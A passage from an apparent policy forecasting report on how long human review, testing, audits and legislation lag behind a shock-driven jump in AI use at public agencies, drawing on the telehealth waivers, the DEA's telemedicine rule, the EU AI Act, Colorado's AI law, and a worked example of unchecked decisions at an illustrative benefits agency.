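The lag also depends on whether tasks are done one after another or at the same time. Suppose the invented benefits agency needs nine months to test its AI system and nine months to hire enough reviewers. The lag is the full 18 months if the director waits for the test results before hiring anyone, but only nine if both jobs start at once.

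### Review, testing and audits

Human review can recover quickly when the reviewers are still employed. YouTube was bringing its reviewers back about six months after it sent them home, and Michigan's hospital switched off its unmanageable sepsis alerts within weeks. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has to recruit and train new ones while unchecked decisions pile up.

Suppose AI makes 10,400 decisions a month at the benefits agency, and the agency takes six months to raise its review capacity from 4,000 decisions a month to 12,000. By then, 38,400 decisions have gone unchecked. The lag is over because reviewers can keep up with new decisions, but they have only 1,600 spare checks a month and need two more years to clear the backlog. Some wrongly refused applicants could wait most of those two years before anyone looks at their case.

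Independent testing is slower. The first independent test of the Epic Deterioration Index appeared about a year after Michigan started using it, and a larger test followed in 2023. A hospital that tests a tool only on its own patients can finish sooner, though Stanford still took several months.

Contracts and audits depend on the budget calendar. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) point out in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that fixed budget cycles limit what an agency can spend on new oversight outside its annual funding, so a need that arises just after a budget passes can wait most of a year. Standard purchasing rules also require agencies to check a supplier's price and stability, but not how its AI stores data or withstands attack, so an agency may have to rewrite the contract as well as fund the new oversight.

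Auditors can be quick when a problem is already public. California's auditor reported on the unemployment agency's fraud tools in 2021, within a year of the payment freeze. By contrast, the Department of Veterans Affairs had been using software to grant some survivors' claims for about six years when the inspector general published a review of it.

### Medicare's temporary telehealth rules

Medicare's telehealth rules provide the clearest timeline of a law trying to catch up with a shock. Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for telehealth only in rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to a clinic or another approved site for the call. The dates below come from *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), an explainer by the health policy research organisation KFF, and from Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty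 Persists*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The health secretary waives many of the restrictions |
| 2020 to 2025 | Congress extends the waivers several times |
| 1 October 2025 | The waivers lapse during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restores them, with retroactive effect |
| 31 January 2026 | They lapse again |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extends them to 31 December 2027, the longest extension so far |

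The permission came within weeks of the outbreak. Almost seven years later, most of it is still temporary. If the current extension runs to its end, the temporary rules will have lasted seven years and nine months.

Telehealth became routine in the meantime. Health Capital Topics cites an American Medical Association survey in which 71.4% of physicians used it weekly in 2024, up from 25.1% in 2018. A bill to make several of the changes permanent has support from both parties, but as of March 2026 no vote had been scheduled.

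Congress probably keeps extending the waivers because that is the easiest choice. A lapse hurts patients immediately, as the 24% drop in telehealth's share of visits in October 2025 showed. A permanent law would require Congress to settle what telehealth costs, which KFF considers hard to assess because easier access can add appointments as well as replace in-person ones. Doctors and patients have built their habits around the waivers, so each further year makes a return to the old rules less realistic, though waiting for better evidence is a reasonable position.

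Congress did act early on mental health care. A 2021 appropriations act permanently let patients receive it remotely at home, anywhere in the country. As a safeguard, the act required patients to see their provider in person within six months before their first remote appointment and every year afterwards. Congress has repeatedly postponed that requirement, which is now due to start in January 2028, so nobody has yet had to comply with it.

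Records also take years to improve. The agency that runs Medicare has until 2027 to introduce billing codes that identify visits delivered through outside online platforms. By then, auditors will have waited about seven years for a way to compare these platforms with ordinary clinics using billing records.

### Remote prescribing of controlled drugs

Opioids, ADHD stimulants and other controlled drugs have their own rules. In 2008, Congress passed a law named after Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin. He got it from an online pharmacy, with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The act generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing such drugs online. One of its exceptions depends on a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

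The DEA published the rule creating this registration on 2 December 2026, 18 years after the act. Until then, clinicians relied on temporary permission from 2020, which the agency renewed periodically, as Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026) reports.

DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two registrations. One lets qualified practitioners prescribe drugs in the less tightly controlled categories. The other lets specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors also prescribe those in schedule II, which includes the main ADHD stimulants. The rule has a long timetable:

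- 17 January 2025: the DEA proposes the rule, and later receives 6,475 comments.
- 1 January 2027: the final rule takes effect.
- 15 August 2027: the temporary permission ends.
- 1 January 2028: pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions.
- 1 January 2032: the prescribers must start reporting too.

The DEA published the rule 22 months after proposing it, but most of the delay came in the five years before that proposal. As with Medicare, the checks start after access does, and the last reporting duty begins almost 12 years after the DEA relaxed the old requirement.

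Some of the consultation time was useful. The DEA had proposed that prescribers check patients' drug records nationwide, but concluded from the comments and state law that this was not feasible. Prescribers must now check records in the states most relevant to the patient and the practitioner. The American Medical Association welcomed the result in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*, while telehealth lobbyists told Vaidya (*DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, 2026) that some provisions could reduce access.

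Prosecution was also slow. In June 2024, the US Justice Department charged the founder and the clinical president of Done, an online ADHD company, with conspiring to distribute the stimulant Adderall illegally. A jury convicted both in November 2025. Although prosecutors could use laws that predated the pandemic, they brought the charges more than four years after the DEA relaxed its rules.

### The EU AI Act

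The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any shock forced it to, and the final version appeared in July 2024. The strictest duties in the European Commission's *AI Act* cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets essential services.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law called the digital omnibus postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

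| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and access to public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. A system that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.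 In this case, the lags ran one after another because the legislation had to wait for the testing standards.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only delayed its demands on high-risk systems without easing them, though they were excessive from the start. If many governments come to share that view, the dates could move again. A forecaster should therefore treat December 2027 as the earliest date the demands could apply to the listed uses.

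The European Union's final text also exempts systems from the high-risk duties if they reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same system, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

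A shock in 2027 could therefore lead many employers to adopt tools that stay outside the rules for years. The exemption may be narrower in practice, because AI products change often and a major update could count as a significant change of design. But the exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major updates, even those that would make the product safer.

### The EU's emergency exception

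High-risk systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. Article 46 allows an exception because rapid availability of new technology may be crucial for health and safety (European Commission, *Recital 130*). *Article 46* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the full procedure.

1. Someone asks a national market surveillance authority to allow a specific system for exceptional reasons, such as public security, people's lives and health, or key infrastructure.
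2. The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the act's technical requirements. The permission lasts for a limited period while the normal assessment goes ahead.
3. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. Without an objection, the permission stands.
4. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

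Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have permission if the situation is urgent enough. They must apply for permission while using it or soon after, and if they are refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Discarding results can't undo decisions people have already acted on, such as sending an ambulance to one address before another.

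Article 46 is stricter than the US waivers for federal agencies because it postpones the procedure but keeps the requirements, which may make it hard to use. If an authority has to judge a system's accuracy in the first week of an epidemic, with most of the standards still missing, it may refuse the system or approve it on little evidence. Benefits offices can't use the faster route for police and civil protection. AI in some regulated products, including medical devices, follows the emergency rules for those products instead of Article 46.

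Until December 2027, the exception will rarely matter for the listed uses because the requirements do not yet apply to them. An employer or agency that adopts such a system in a hurry before then does not need the exception.

### A state law that never took effect

Colorado passed one of the first broad AI laws in the United States in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state then delayed it to 30 June. On 14 May 2026, after industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. About two years and seven months will have passed between the state's first law and its first enforceable duties.

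The replacement law is also narrower. It drops the duty of AI developers and users to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). People can still correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider a decision against them, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that many of the organisations likely to make such decisions are exempt. A forecaster who assumed in 2024 that the original law would arrive late would have been wrong about both its content and its date.

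The law may have little effect at first, even after the new date. By October the attorney general had published only draft rules, and had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies can't plan around such a promise, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The request is understandable, since companies have to hire and train people to carry out the human reviews, but granting it would add another year to the lag.

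### Checking as the bottleneck

AI speeds up work that people then have to check, but often does not speed up the checking. Security teams have had AI tools for longer than most public offices, and many already have this problem. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of teams that monitor computer networks could not keep up with their alerts. They use the term "speed asymmetry" for the general pattern, in which an employee can start using an AI tool in minutes but an organisation needs months or years to develop a rule for it. For example, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive data into chatbots, but many had begun using them months earlier. The argument draws on existing literature and does not measure the lag, so it is better evidence that rules lag behind adoption than of how long the lag lasts.

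An organisation can't check AI use it doesn't know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water companies, held between December 2025 and April 2026. At all but one company, managers described widespread use of AI tools that the company had not approved, and some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used them. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early.

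The managers reported no major incidents. People were still reading the results, and the researchers found no unapproved use in safety-critical systems. These are managers' impressions, and managers who don't know how much their staff use AI may not know about its mistakes either. For a forecast, the immediate concern is that oversight at such a company would start late, because the company would first have to find out which tools its staff were using.

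### Rules that are out of date on arrival

The same delay leaves oversight further behind when AI improves faster. If AI began to improve twice as fast, it would change as much in the 22 months it took to write a rule like the DEA's as it used to in 44. During a six-month accuracy test, it would change as much as it used to in a year, and the agency might have replaced the tested version before the results arrived.

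The EU has already had to revise its rules as AI changed. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that was not in the 2021 proposal. Two years after the final act appeared, the digital omnibus banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

Forecasters should check what a pending rule requires before they count its start date as the end of the lag, because some rules go out of date quickly. A rule that names a technique or approves a particular version can become obsolete within a year, but a duty to recheck a random sample of decisions every month applies to any system, however capable.

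### The case for a shorter lag

Governments can write emergency rules in days, and existing laws still apply. A hospital remains responsible for negligent care when its staff use AI, and an employer can break discrimination law whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant.

Telehealth supports this view, since years without permanent rules did not lead to the disorder that a long lag might suggest. Federal investigators found that only 0.2% of the providers who billed Medicare for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic had billing patterns that posed a high risk to the programme. According to KFF, clinicians generally followed Medicare's requirements for ordinary remote consultations. State and federal agencies sued several telehealth companies over fraudulent claims, but the investigators found little sign of widespread abuse. The investigations mainly concerned billing, so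 they provide less evidence about the quality of care.

Existing duties worked well for telehealth partly because a video call leaves a licensed clinician in charge, usually one licensed in the patient's state. No licensed person is in charge when AI decides a benefit claim alone. The agency is still answerable for mistakes, but Salahuddin and colleagues argue that often no department within it is, because staff use of AI falls outside the formal responsibilities of IT, security, legal and purchasing. A wrongly refused applicant also has to discover the error before liability can help.

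Emergency rules are fast mostly when they permit or forbid something. A health secretary can waive a restriction with a signature, and a company can block a chatbot in an afternoon. But a rule that requires people to examine thousands of decisions takes effect only as fast as the agency can find examiners. If an agency already has reviewers, audit plans and a working appeals process when the shock comes, its lag can be close to the short end of each range.

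### Lags by part of oversight

The ranges in the table are judgements based on a few cases. A forecaster should count the wait from the date of the shock, so the full legislative lag applies only if work on the rules has not begun by then. For a shock in January 2027, the wait for the EU's rules on listed uses would be about 11 months, although the whole process will have taken more than six years.

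| Part of oversight | Measured cases | Range for a forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency permission | Medicare waivers within weeks; 15 days for objections under Article 46 | Days to weeks | KFF, artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| Human review | Weeks for Michigan's alerts; about 6 months for YouTube | 1 to 6 months, longer if the staff have gone | Wong and colleagues, YouTube |
| Independent testing | Several months at Stanford; 1 and 3 years for the Epic index | 4 months to 3 years | Reuter, Singh and colleagues, Byrd and colleagues |
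| Contracts and audits | Less than a year in California; about 6 years for survivors' claims | 1 to 2 years, longer if nobody complains | California State Auditor, VA Office of Inspector General |
| Agency rules | 22 months from proposal to publication; more than 6 years from the temporary permission | 2 to 7 years | DEA |
| State legislation | 2 years and 7 months from the first law to the first duties | 2 to 4 years | Lowenstein Sandler |
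| National and EU legislation | Nearly 7 years and still temporary for Medicare; more than 6 years for the EU's high-risk rules | 6 years or more | Health Capital Topics, European Parliament |

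## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecaster can combine the chance of a shock with the estimates of the jump, its persistence and the oversight lag in six steps.

1. Choose a type of shock, find its yearly probability, and convert that to the period of the forecast.
2. Estimate the jump in AI use.
3. Apply a persistence ratio. The later level of use is the level expected by then plus the ratio times the jump.
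4. Set the oversight lag. For human review, this means estimating how many decisions reviewers can check at the start and how fast that number grows.
5. Compute the oversight gap by subtracting the decisions reviewers can check each month from those AI makes, and adding up the differences until reviewers catch up.
6. Repeat the calculation with lower and higher inputs, and report the range.

### How often shocks happen

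Many published estimates cover several years at once. This formula converts them, assuming the risk is the same every year:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − chance over n years)^(1/n)

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID, which killed about 0.33 people per 1,000 a year, will occur about once every 59 years. The estimate combines the intensity of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, measured as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019.

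However, restrictions kept COVID's death toll down. If COVID would have killed eight times as many people without them, as modelling suggests for some countries, an equally dangerous epidemic comes only once every 209 years on average. A person who lives to 100 would still have a 38% chance of experiencing one. The yearly chance could roughly triple in the coming decades if new diseases emerge three times as often.

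Restrictions and fear of infection did more than the death rate to move appointments online, so neither figure is quite right for this forecast. A government might close offices for a disease much milder than COVID, or keep them open during a worse one.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated outbreaks instead of relying on historical counts. Their paper, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, puts the chance of a pandemic with COVID's death toll at 2% to 3% a year. They consider their estimates a lower bound because they left out many pathogens, as well as laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates a 4.2% chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people. In 2023, the forecasting company Airfinity estimated a 27.5% chance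 of a pandemic as deadly as COVID by 2033, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic*.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a 5% to 25% chance, over five years, of a reasonable worst case in which up to half the population falls ill.

Recessions are much more common. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, lists 12 that began between 1948 and 2020. That is a rate of 16% a year over those 73 years, which is slightly too high because the period begins and ends with a recession. FRED's *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States* (2026) shows no new recession by August 2026, and including the years since 2020 lowers the rate to 15%.

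Only three of the 12 recessions lasted more than a year, which matters if a forecast depends on long budget cuts. But a recession's official length can understate how long the disruption lasts. The 2020 recession was the shortest, at two months, but disruption to offices and clinics continued for far longer.

Current expectations are a reason to forecast somewhat below the base rate for the next year or two. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), economists put the chance that output would fall in that quarter at 13.3%, down from 25.1% three months earlier. One quarter of falling output is not necessarily a recession. Econbrowser's blog post *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that in a 30 November survey of macroeconomists, the most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later.

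In the UK government's scenario for a cyberattack on a water company, the company can no longer monitor or control its systems, and a large population may wait months for normal service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5% to 25%. The government assesses malicious risks over two years instead of five because they change faster, so the same range implies a higher yearly chance than it does for a pandemic.

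| Shock | Published estimate | Yearly chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic as intense as COVID was | Once in 59 years | 1.7% | Marani and colleagues |
| Pandemic as intense as COVID might have been without restrictions | Once in 209 years | 0.5% | Marani and colleagues |
| Pandemic with COVID's death toll | Once in 33 to 50 years | 2% to 3% | Madhav and colleagues |
| Respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths | 35% in a decade | 4.2% | Center for Global Development |
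| Pandemic as deadly as COVID | 27.5% in ten years | 3.2% | Fortune |
| Pandemic from an unknown pathogen, UK worst case | 5% to 25% in five years | 1.0% to 5.6% | UK government |
| US recession | 12 in 79 years | 15% | NBER, FRED |
| US recession of more than a year | 3 in 79 years | 4% | NBER, FRED |
| Cyberattack on UK water infrastructure | 5% to 25% in two years | 2.5% to 13% | Infosecurity Magazine |

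Verbal labels are less reliable than these numbers. The UK government's guide calls a 5% to 25% likelihood of a pandemic "high", while Infosecurity Magazine gives the label for the same range as "highly unlikely".

### Shocks that also cut the supply of AI

The economists in the FT-Booth survey thought the most likely cause of the next recession was a collapse in AI spending. Large cloud companies plan to raise their investment $500 billion above its 2026 level, and Econbrowser questions whether financial markets will keep paying for it. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, depending on the definition, so a fall in AI spending could easily lead to a wider crash.

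In such a recession, employers would have a strong reason to replace staff just as some AI providers were raising prices or going out of business. This could help or hinder the jump. Owners of finished data centres might rent them out cheaply to recover some of their costs. But an agency whose supplier had failed would need a new contract and a new connection to its records, which could take longer than the emergency.

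Digital failures have a more direct effect. After the global IT outage of July 2024, the UK government added "digital resilience failure" and two data infrastructure risks to its risk register. An agency that lets AI decide half its claims would lose half its output in a similar outage, and its applicants would face a queue instead of unchecked decisions. A forecaster should therefore make separate estimates for recessions with and without an AI collapse, and treat a long outage as a test of fallback capacity.

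### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A large benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a month. AI decides 10,000 of them, and that number would stay the same without a shock. Reviewers can check 15,000 AI decisions a month, and hiring raises that limit by 1,000 each month.

A shock then raises the number of claims AI decides steadily from 10,000 to 50,000 a month by month 2, an increase of 40,000. The forecaster chooses a persistence ratio of 0.35, close to the figure for remote work, so by month 24 AI decides 10,000 + 0.35 × 40,000 = 24,000 claims a month. Between months 2 and 24, the monthly number falls steadily by about 1,182 each month.

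| Month | AI decisions a month | Reviewers can check | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| 6 | 45,300 | 21,000 | 24,300 |
| 12 | 38,200 | 27,000 | 11,200 |
| 17 | 32,300 | 32,000 | 300 |
| 24 | 24,000 | 39,000 | 0 |

On a graph, the monthly number of unchecked decisions forms two triangles, so the total is easy to compute.

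- Rise: AI decisions overtake the reviewers about eight days after the shock, and the excess grows to 33,000 over the next 1.74 months. That adds ½ × 1.74 × 33,000, or about 28,700 unchecked decisions.
- Fall: AI use drops by 1,182 a month while checking grows by 1,000, so the excess shrinks by 2,182 a month and disappears after 15.12 months. That adds ½ × 15.12 × 33,000, or about 249,500.

The gap closes just after month 17, by which time about 278,000 decisions have gone unchecked. If the agency keeps hiring and reviewers use their spare time to check those decisions, they finish around month 35.

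If 4% of the AI's decisions are wrong, the unchecked decisions include about 11,100 errors. Reviewers also check about 403,000 AI decisions over the same period, and if they miss a fifth of the errors, another 3,200 get through. Caseworkers with a 3% error rate would have made about 8,300 errors on the unchecked claims, so using AI adds about 2,800 errors there. The 4% average may not hold, because the agency probably gave AI its simplest claims first, and the 40,000 added by the shock are likely to be harder.

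### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the error rate at 4%.

| Change | Gap closes near month | Unchecked decisions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 278,000 | 11,100 |
| Persistence ratio of 0.1 | 15 | 235,000 | 9,400 |
| Persistence ratio of 0.5 | 19 | 314,000 | 12,600 |
| Full persistence | 35 | 573,000 | 22,900 |
| AI use reaches 24,000 by month 12 instead of 24 | 11 | 180,000 | 7,200 |
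| Checking grows by 2,000 a month | 12 | 178,000 | 7,100 |
| Reviewers can check 30,000 at the start | 10 | 83,000 | 3,300 |
| The shock also removes a third of the reviewers | 19 | 369,000 | 14,800 |
| AI use peaks at 30,000 instead of 50,000 | 10 | 63,000 | 2,500 |

The excess at the peak matters most. Halving the jump cuts the number of unchecked decisions by more than three quarters, and doubling the initial review capacity cuts it by 70%. The reason is that a larger excess means both more unchecked decisions each month and more months before reviewers catch up:

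unchecked decisions after the peak = (excess at the peak)² ÷ (2 × monthly fall in the excess)

The persistence ratio affects the forecast less than its prominence in the debate suggests. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5, roughly the range seen after the pandemic, adds only about 79,000 unchecked decisions, because most of the gap builds up before use differs much between the two cases. How quickly use falls matters more. If use falls to the same 24,000 one year earlier, the gap shrinks by about 98,000. A forecaster who has only the two-year ratio should therefore also look for monthly figures, which show how quickly use fell.

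Full persistence, by contrast, doubles the gap. It deserves substantial weight for AI because an agency that has abolished its caseworkers' posts may be unable to return to human casework.

The example also assumes that, without the shock, AI would have kept deciding 10,000 claims a month. If that number would instead have grown by 500 each month, a ratio of 0.35 leaves AI deciding about 35,700 claims in month 24, and the gap rises to 358,000. The shock did not cause all of that increase, but reviewers still have to deal with all of it.

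Changing one input at a time makes the range too narrow, because a shock bad enough to remove a third of the reviewers also makes caseworkers less likely to return. With both full persistence and the loss of reviewers, the gap reaches 760,000 and doesn't close until month 40. If the shock and the jump have happened, a fair summary for this agency would be a middle estimate of about 280,000 and a range from about 80,000 to 760,000.

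### From the size of the gap to a probability

The example says nothing about how likely such a jump is. For that, the forecaster needs a question with a definite answer, such as this one about a named US benefits agency:

*Will a US recession or a pandemic emergency begin between January 2027 and December 2029, and will the agency then let AI decide more than 30% of claims in any month of the following 12 without prior human review?*

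The question resolves using NBER's dates for a recession, a federal emergency declaration for a pandemic, and the agency's case records for everything else. It should stay open until at least the end of 2031, because NBER sometimes dates a recession long after it has begun.

Each chance in the table assumes all earlier steps have happened. The first row combines a yearly recession risk of 8%, 12% or 16% with a yearly pandemic risk of 1%, 2.5% or 5%. The other rows are guesses that a forecaster would replace with facts about the agency.

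| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recession or pandemic begins within the three years | 24% | 37% | 49% |
| Staff can't decide at least 30% of claims | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| An authorised tool could decide that many alone | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Officials let it do so without prior review | 30% | 66% | 85% |
| All four | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13% |

The middle forecast is 0.37 × 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 2%. The high forecast is more than 100 times the low one, mainly because each is the product of four uncertain numbers. The estimate in the third row is the most likely to become outdated, since AI is improving quickly and agencies are connecting more tools to their records.

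Once a shock has begun, the middle estimate rises to 5.8% (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.66). If the forecaster thinks the agency has a 2% chance of passing the same threshold in a year without a shock, the shock adds about four percentage points.

### Why the chances are not independent

If officials would remove prior review in only 30% of all shocks, a forecaster who put that 30% into the table instead of the 66% chance would get a final answer of 1%, half the correct figure.

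The mistake is easiest to see if we divide shocks into two groups. Four in five are mild, with a 10% chance of a severe staff shortage and a 15% chance that officials remove review. One in five is severe, and those chances are 85% and 90%.

The chance that a shock leads to both a shortage and the removal of review is 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 16.5%. Multiplying the average chance of a shortage (25%) by the average chance of removing review (30%) gives only 7.5%. This is too low because most shortages come from severe shocks, in which officials are also much more willing to remove review. If there is a shortage, the chance that they remove review is 16.5 ÷ 25, or 66%.

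Some links work in the other direction. If a collapse in AI spending caused the recession, staff shortages could be worse, but fewer AI tools might be available. Lowering the third row from 35% to 20% for such a recession would reduce the middle answer from 2.1% to 1.2%.

The same dependence has the opposite effect on the chance that at least one agency passes the threshold. If 20 similar agencies each had a 2.1% chance of passing 30%, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 35%. But a recession or pandemic hits all of them or none. With the mild and severe shocks above, and tools that vary independently between agencies, the chance is only about 10%. Forecasters who ignore the shared shock will overestimate the chance that the problem appears somewhere and underestimate how many agencies it affects when it does.

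### How forecasts made in the pandemic turned out

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts, which forecasters need to check whether their probabilities are too high or too low. The pandemic provides a few resolved forecasts from other fields.

*Why working from home will stick*, a 2021 paper by Barrero and colleagues, correctly predicted that remote work would last, and it has stayed at around four times its earlier level.

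Salon, Conway and colleagues (2021) collected more specific predictions in *The potential stickiness of pandemic-induced behavior changes in the United States*. Between July and October 2020, they asked 7,613 adults about their habits before the pandemic and the habits they expected afterwards. Before the pandemic, 13% of workers worked remotely at least a few times a week, and 26% expected to do so after it. Another 14% expected to work remotely a few times a month.

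The survey measured the share of people working at home and the later figures measure the share of days, so comparing them requires an assumption about how many days each group worked at home. If the frequent group did so four days out of five and the occasional group half a day a week, 22% of days would be worked at home. The actual share in 2026 is about 26%, so respondents correctly predicted the direction of the change but probably slightly underestimated its size.

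Respondents were also sensible about online shopping. Before the pandemic, 59% bought durable goods online at least a few times a month, and 63% expected to do so afterwards. Salon and colleagues called this a continuation of the existing trend, and US online shopping as a whole did end up on that trend. Respondents expected a larger change in groceries, from 21% to 30%, but we can't tell from the general retail figures whether that happened.

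Companies with far more data did worse. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, doubled its workforce, and Amazon added 427,300 employees in ten months. Growth in online sales then fell from 42% in 2020 to 6.5% in 2022, and both companies made large layoffs. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, admitted in 2022, "It's now clear that bet didn't pay off" (quoted in Marketplace Pulse's *E-Commerce Finally Returns to Its COVID Peak*).

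The companies were measuring what people bought while many shops were closed or felt unsafe. The survey asked people who had several months' experience of both ways of living what they would do once they had a choice again, and why. More than 40% of business travellers expected to fly less for work, and two thirds of that group gave reasons likely to last, mainly that video calls had proved useful. Among people who planned fewer personal flights, nearly half the reductions came from worries about the pandemic that were likely to fade.

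A forecaster could ask managers the same kind of question a few months after a forced move to AI. Managers who say "we have nobody else to do it" will probably go back to using people if they can hire staff again, while those who say "it clears the queue at half the cost" will probably keep the AI. The answers would be less reliable than those about home working because managers may not know about the system's mistakes yet.

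These cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and they are well known partly because of how they turned out. They also date from after the pandemic began, so they are better evidence about estimating how long a change will last once a shock is under way than about predicting a jump in advance.

### Three ways to get the forecast wrong

Shopify mistakenly extrapolated from the peak. In spring 2020, a forecaster who took the 16.3% online share as the new starting point and added the old growth rate would have predicted a share of about 19% for the second quarter of 2023. The actual share was 15.3%. The same mistake in the worked example would be to assume full persistence without evidence that the staff will not return.

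A forecaster who has no information about the cause of persistence should start between full persistence and full reversal. Full reversal is as easy to assume as full persistence, especially after reading about Shopify. That assumption worked fairly well for online shopping, where a return to trend would have meant 14.4% in that quarter, but it was badly wrong for remote work, giving about 7% of days at home when the true figure is 26%.

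The least obvious of these errors is assuming that a waiver will be temporary because it has an end date. Some emergency permissions do end on schedule, as many of the FDA's did in November 2023. But Medicare's telehealth waivers are still in force almost seven years after they began. Suppose the agency's AI decides claims under a 90-day waiver. If the waiver ends after three months and AI use returns at once to 10,000, about 61,000 decisions go unchecked. If officials keep renewing it, the figure is the original 278,000. The forecaster should estimate the chance of renewal and report both results.

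## Preparing safeguards before a shock

An institution can decide what AI may do in an emergency, test the tools and train extra reviewers while it still has the staff and time. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, examined the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that crises speed up the use of existing laws and procedures but rarely create new ones. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and institutions to act together. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcing a common response, and national governments mostly improvised.

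The institutions that turned to software in 2020 fit the pattern, though three cases can't establish a rule. Chatham House was also asking how governments might respond to a crisis that AI causes, not how to use AI during one. YouTube already had staff to hear appeals when its software took over from reviewers, so it soon learned about wrongful removals. California's unemployment agency had no routine for measuring the accuracy of its fraud tools when it froze more than a million claims.

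Governments' existing emergency rules for AI mainly cover permission to use it. Article 46 of the EU AI Act and the waivers in the US memorandum M-25-21 set out how officials can allow a system that has not met the normal requirements. Neither requires an agency to keep reviewers in reserve or practise working without AI, so each institution has to plan for that itself.

### Choose the tasks

An emergency plan starts by listing which tasks AI may and may not take over. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four levels of human control for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water networks. The last column of the table applies them to the invented benefits agency.

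| Level | What people do | Example in infrastructure | Emergency use at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | Acknowledging applications |
| On the loop | Supervise, and step in if needed | Predicting when equipment needs repair | Granting simple claims |
| In the loop | Approve each action beforehand | Restoring service after a failure | Refusing or reducing a benefit |
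| In command | Set the goals and limits | Managing a crisis | Starting, widening or ending the emergency use of AI |

Sharma and Pursiainen have not tested this scheme, and they focus mainly on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Under the scheme, human control increases with the harm a mistake could do. That principle still suits a benefits agency, because wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly granting one.

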